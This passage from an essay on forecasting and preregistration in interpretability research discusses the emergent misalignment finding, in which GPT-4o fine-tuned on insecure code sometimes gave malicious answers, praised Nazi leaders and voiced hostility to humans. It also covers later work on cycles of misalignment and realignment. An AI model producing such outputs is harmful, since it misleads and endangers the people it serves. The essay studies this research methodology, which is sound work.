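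A recent method tries to measure how much an explanation contributes to a forecast. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), a fixed forecaster predicts how a change to a machine-learning model will affect the model's score on held-out data. It makes the forecast with one of three kinds of information: a description of the experiment, the description plus an explanation written for that experiment, or the description plus an explanation written for a different one. If the average errors are R_D, R_M and R_S respectively, the two gains are

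G_description = R_D − R_M
G_alignment = R_S − R_M

Suppose the error is 0.25 with the description alone, 0.20 with the right explanation and 0.21 with the wrong one. The right explanation reduces the error by 0.05, but the wrong one reduces it by 0.04, so only 0.01 of the improvement depends on having the right explanation. Perhaps the extra text merely prompts the forecaster to be more careful. The method fixes the swapped pairs before the outcomes are known, so nobody can choose an especially unhelpful explanation for comparison.

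One could test shard theory this way on new networks. A shard theorist would write a short explanation for each planned experiment, and forecasters would receive that explanation, one written for a different experiment, or no explanation. A theory that helped only its inventors would do badly, because other people would make the forecasts. However, a forecaster who misunderstood the explanation could make a good theory look useless.

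### What if there is no hypothesis yet?

Preregistration suits studies that begin with a hypothesis, but much interpretability work starts from a network that nobody understands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare interpretability researchers to naturalists studying a complex system. The maze team could not have preregistered a claim about channel 55 in January 2023, because nobody knew then that the channel tracked the cheese. A strict plan might even have done harm by limiting the team to its first list of questions.

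But exploration includes many small tests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. If a test fails, the researchers go back and revise either the division or the hypotheses. They can write down a forecast before every test without fixing the whole project in advance. After Grietzer noticed that channel 55 followed the cheese, for example, Turner could have spent ten seconds writing down the probability that moving the signal would move the mouse.

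Recording predictions before seeing the results protects against hindsight bias, but it prevents selective reporting only if the team keeps the predictions in a dated log and releases the whole log with the results.

Interpretability also has an advantage over psychology. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that its observations are exact and its experiments perfectly reproducible. A team can explore freely on one set of mazes, write down its best hypothesis and the analysis that would test it, and then run the test on mazes it has never seen. A psychologist might need months to recruit new participants for the same kind of test. But new mazes only protect against mistaking a pattern peculiar to the old mazes for a general one. The team would need to retrain the network or test others to find out whether a result is peculiar to one network, as Turner did when he tried the cheese vector on fourteen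 networks.

### The survey before *Emergent Misalignment*

A well-known alignment result of 2025 came from this sort of exploration. A group that included Owain Evans, who leads the research organisation Truthful AI, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of requests for code answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised leading Nazis when asked whom it would invite to dinner. The group called this emergent misalignment. Evans said in an interview with Filan (2025) that they had discovered it more or less by accident, during a project on whether models can describe their own behaviour, and that no theory had led them to look for it.

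Before publishing, the group asked researchers who did not know the results to read a long list of possible experimental results that mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and to judge how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a post that collects early reactions, quotes Evans's description of the survey. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quoted the same description on 26 February 2025, so the survey took place no later than that date.

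This design is simpler than TurnTrout's and better suited to measuring novelty. The group already knew the results of its own experiments, so it didn't need to resolve vague claims later. The other items on the list hid which results were real, as TurnTrout's decoys did, and also provide a comparison. If people find every item surprising, their surprise at the real results means little. Evans's public summary doesn't report the relevant figure, which is how much more surprising they found the real results than the other items. Brier scores also can't be computed from surprise ratings, so the survey doesn't measure the respondents' calibration.

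The survey proved useful almost immediately. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, some people on Twitter said that everyone had expected the result. Evans pointed one critic to the survey, and the critic replied that he simply disagreed with those researchers. He may have expected the result himself, but he was not among the respondents and had left no forecast to check. Another commenter said that he had predicted the result and was still surprised by it. As the post describes it, he had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would have unpredictable effects on others, which is general enough to fit nearly any strange result.

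Later descriptions made the survey sound more formal. Evans called it "a little survey" in an interview with Qureshi, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* refers to a survey of experts, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* refers to "a pre-registered survey of experts" that failed to predict the result. In his descriptions of the survey, Evans doesn't mention preregistration or give the number of respondents.

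Recording predictions from more researchers helps measure a result's novelty, which depends on what the research community expected, but adds little to a test of calibration. If 8 out of 10 researchers are surprised, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such researchers who would be surprised runs from about 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%, provided that the sample is representative.

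### When does a forecast count as right?

Suppose a respondent had instead been asked for the probability that training on insecure code would make GPT-4o give misaligned answers to unrelated questions at least 10% of the time. That claim would be false on the questions the group had preregistered, where the rate was 6%, but true on eight questions selected because they brought out the behaviour, where it was 20%. A forecast about "GPT-4" more generally would be even more ambiguous. Evans told Filan that the rate on those eight questions was much higher in the newer GPT-4.1, and guessed from memory that it was about 60%.

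The preregistered questions serve as a small analysis plan and show what such a plan adds. The 20% figure fairly shows how bad the behaviour can look on suitable questions, but a reader who took it as the rate on open-ended questions in general would overestimate that rate by a factor of about three.

Even with fixed questions, somebody has to decide what counts as a misaligned answer. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a model trained on risky financial advice that gives more of it when a user asks "What is your wish?" It argues that this is overfitting to the training data, and that "emergent misalignment" should mean a broader change of character, such as hostility to humans across many subjects. Under that definition, the usual scoring overstates the effect, and some correct forecasts would become wrong.

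Later experiments can also change a verdict. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow training again produced misaligned models, and at first a few well-behaved examples seemed enough to undo the change. But most of this quick recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. With lengths equalized and meaning unchanged, the models could once more go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A prediction of quick and lasting recovery would have been judged right at first and wrong later. A resolution rule should therefore name the deciding experiment and the date the decision becomes final, even if researchers later learn more.

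*TasteVal* (2026) has stricter rules, which address several problems that the maze questionnaire left open. It isn't an alignment study, and its forecasters are AI models predicting the validation scores of machine-learning experiments, so it provides little evidence of how well alignment researchers can forecast. Under its rules, an experiment counts only if it ran to completion and produced a score, and a language model reads each report to exclude experiments that the coding agent failed to carry out properly. The maze questionnaire had no rule for experiments that nobody ran.

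The error in each forecast is then divided by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the same series of experiments. If scores had moved by 0.02 on average, a forecast that missed by 0.01 would have a scaled error of 0.5. This makes forecasts comparable between tasks whose scores move by very different amounts.

To estimate the error no forecaster could avoid, *TasteVal* reports 24 experiments, each run nine times with new random seeds. The variation between runs implies a minimum error of about 0.211 on the same scale, or a miss of about 0.004 in the example above. Ranking two forecasters by much smaller differences would be pointless unless they had made many forecasts.

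Reader D's forecast about the far corners of very large mazes needed a precise check because Turner's rough guess was so close to D's threshold of 33%. Measuring a rate near 33% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 8,500 independent runs. The maze team ran 10,000 mazes for its regressions, so it could have measured the success rate in D's forecast this precisely if the question had specified the mazes and the edit.
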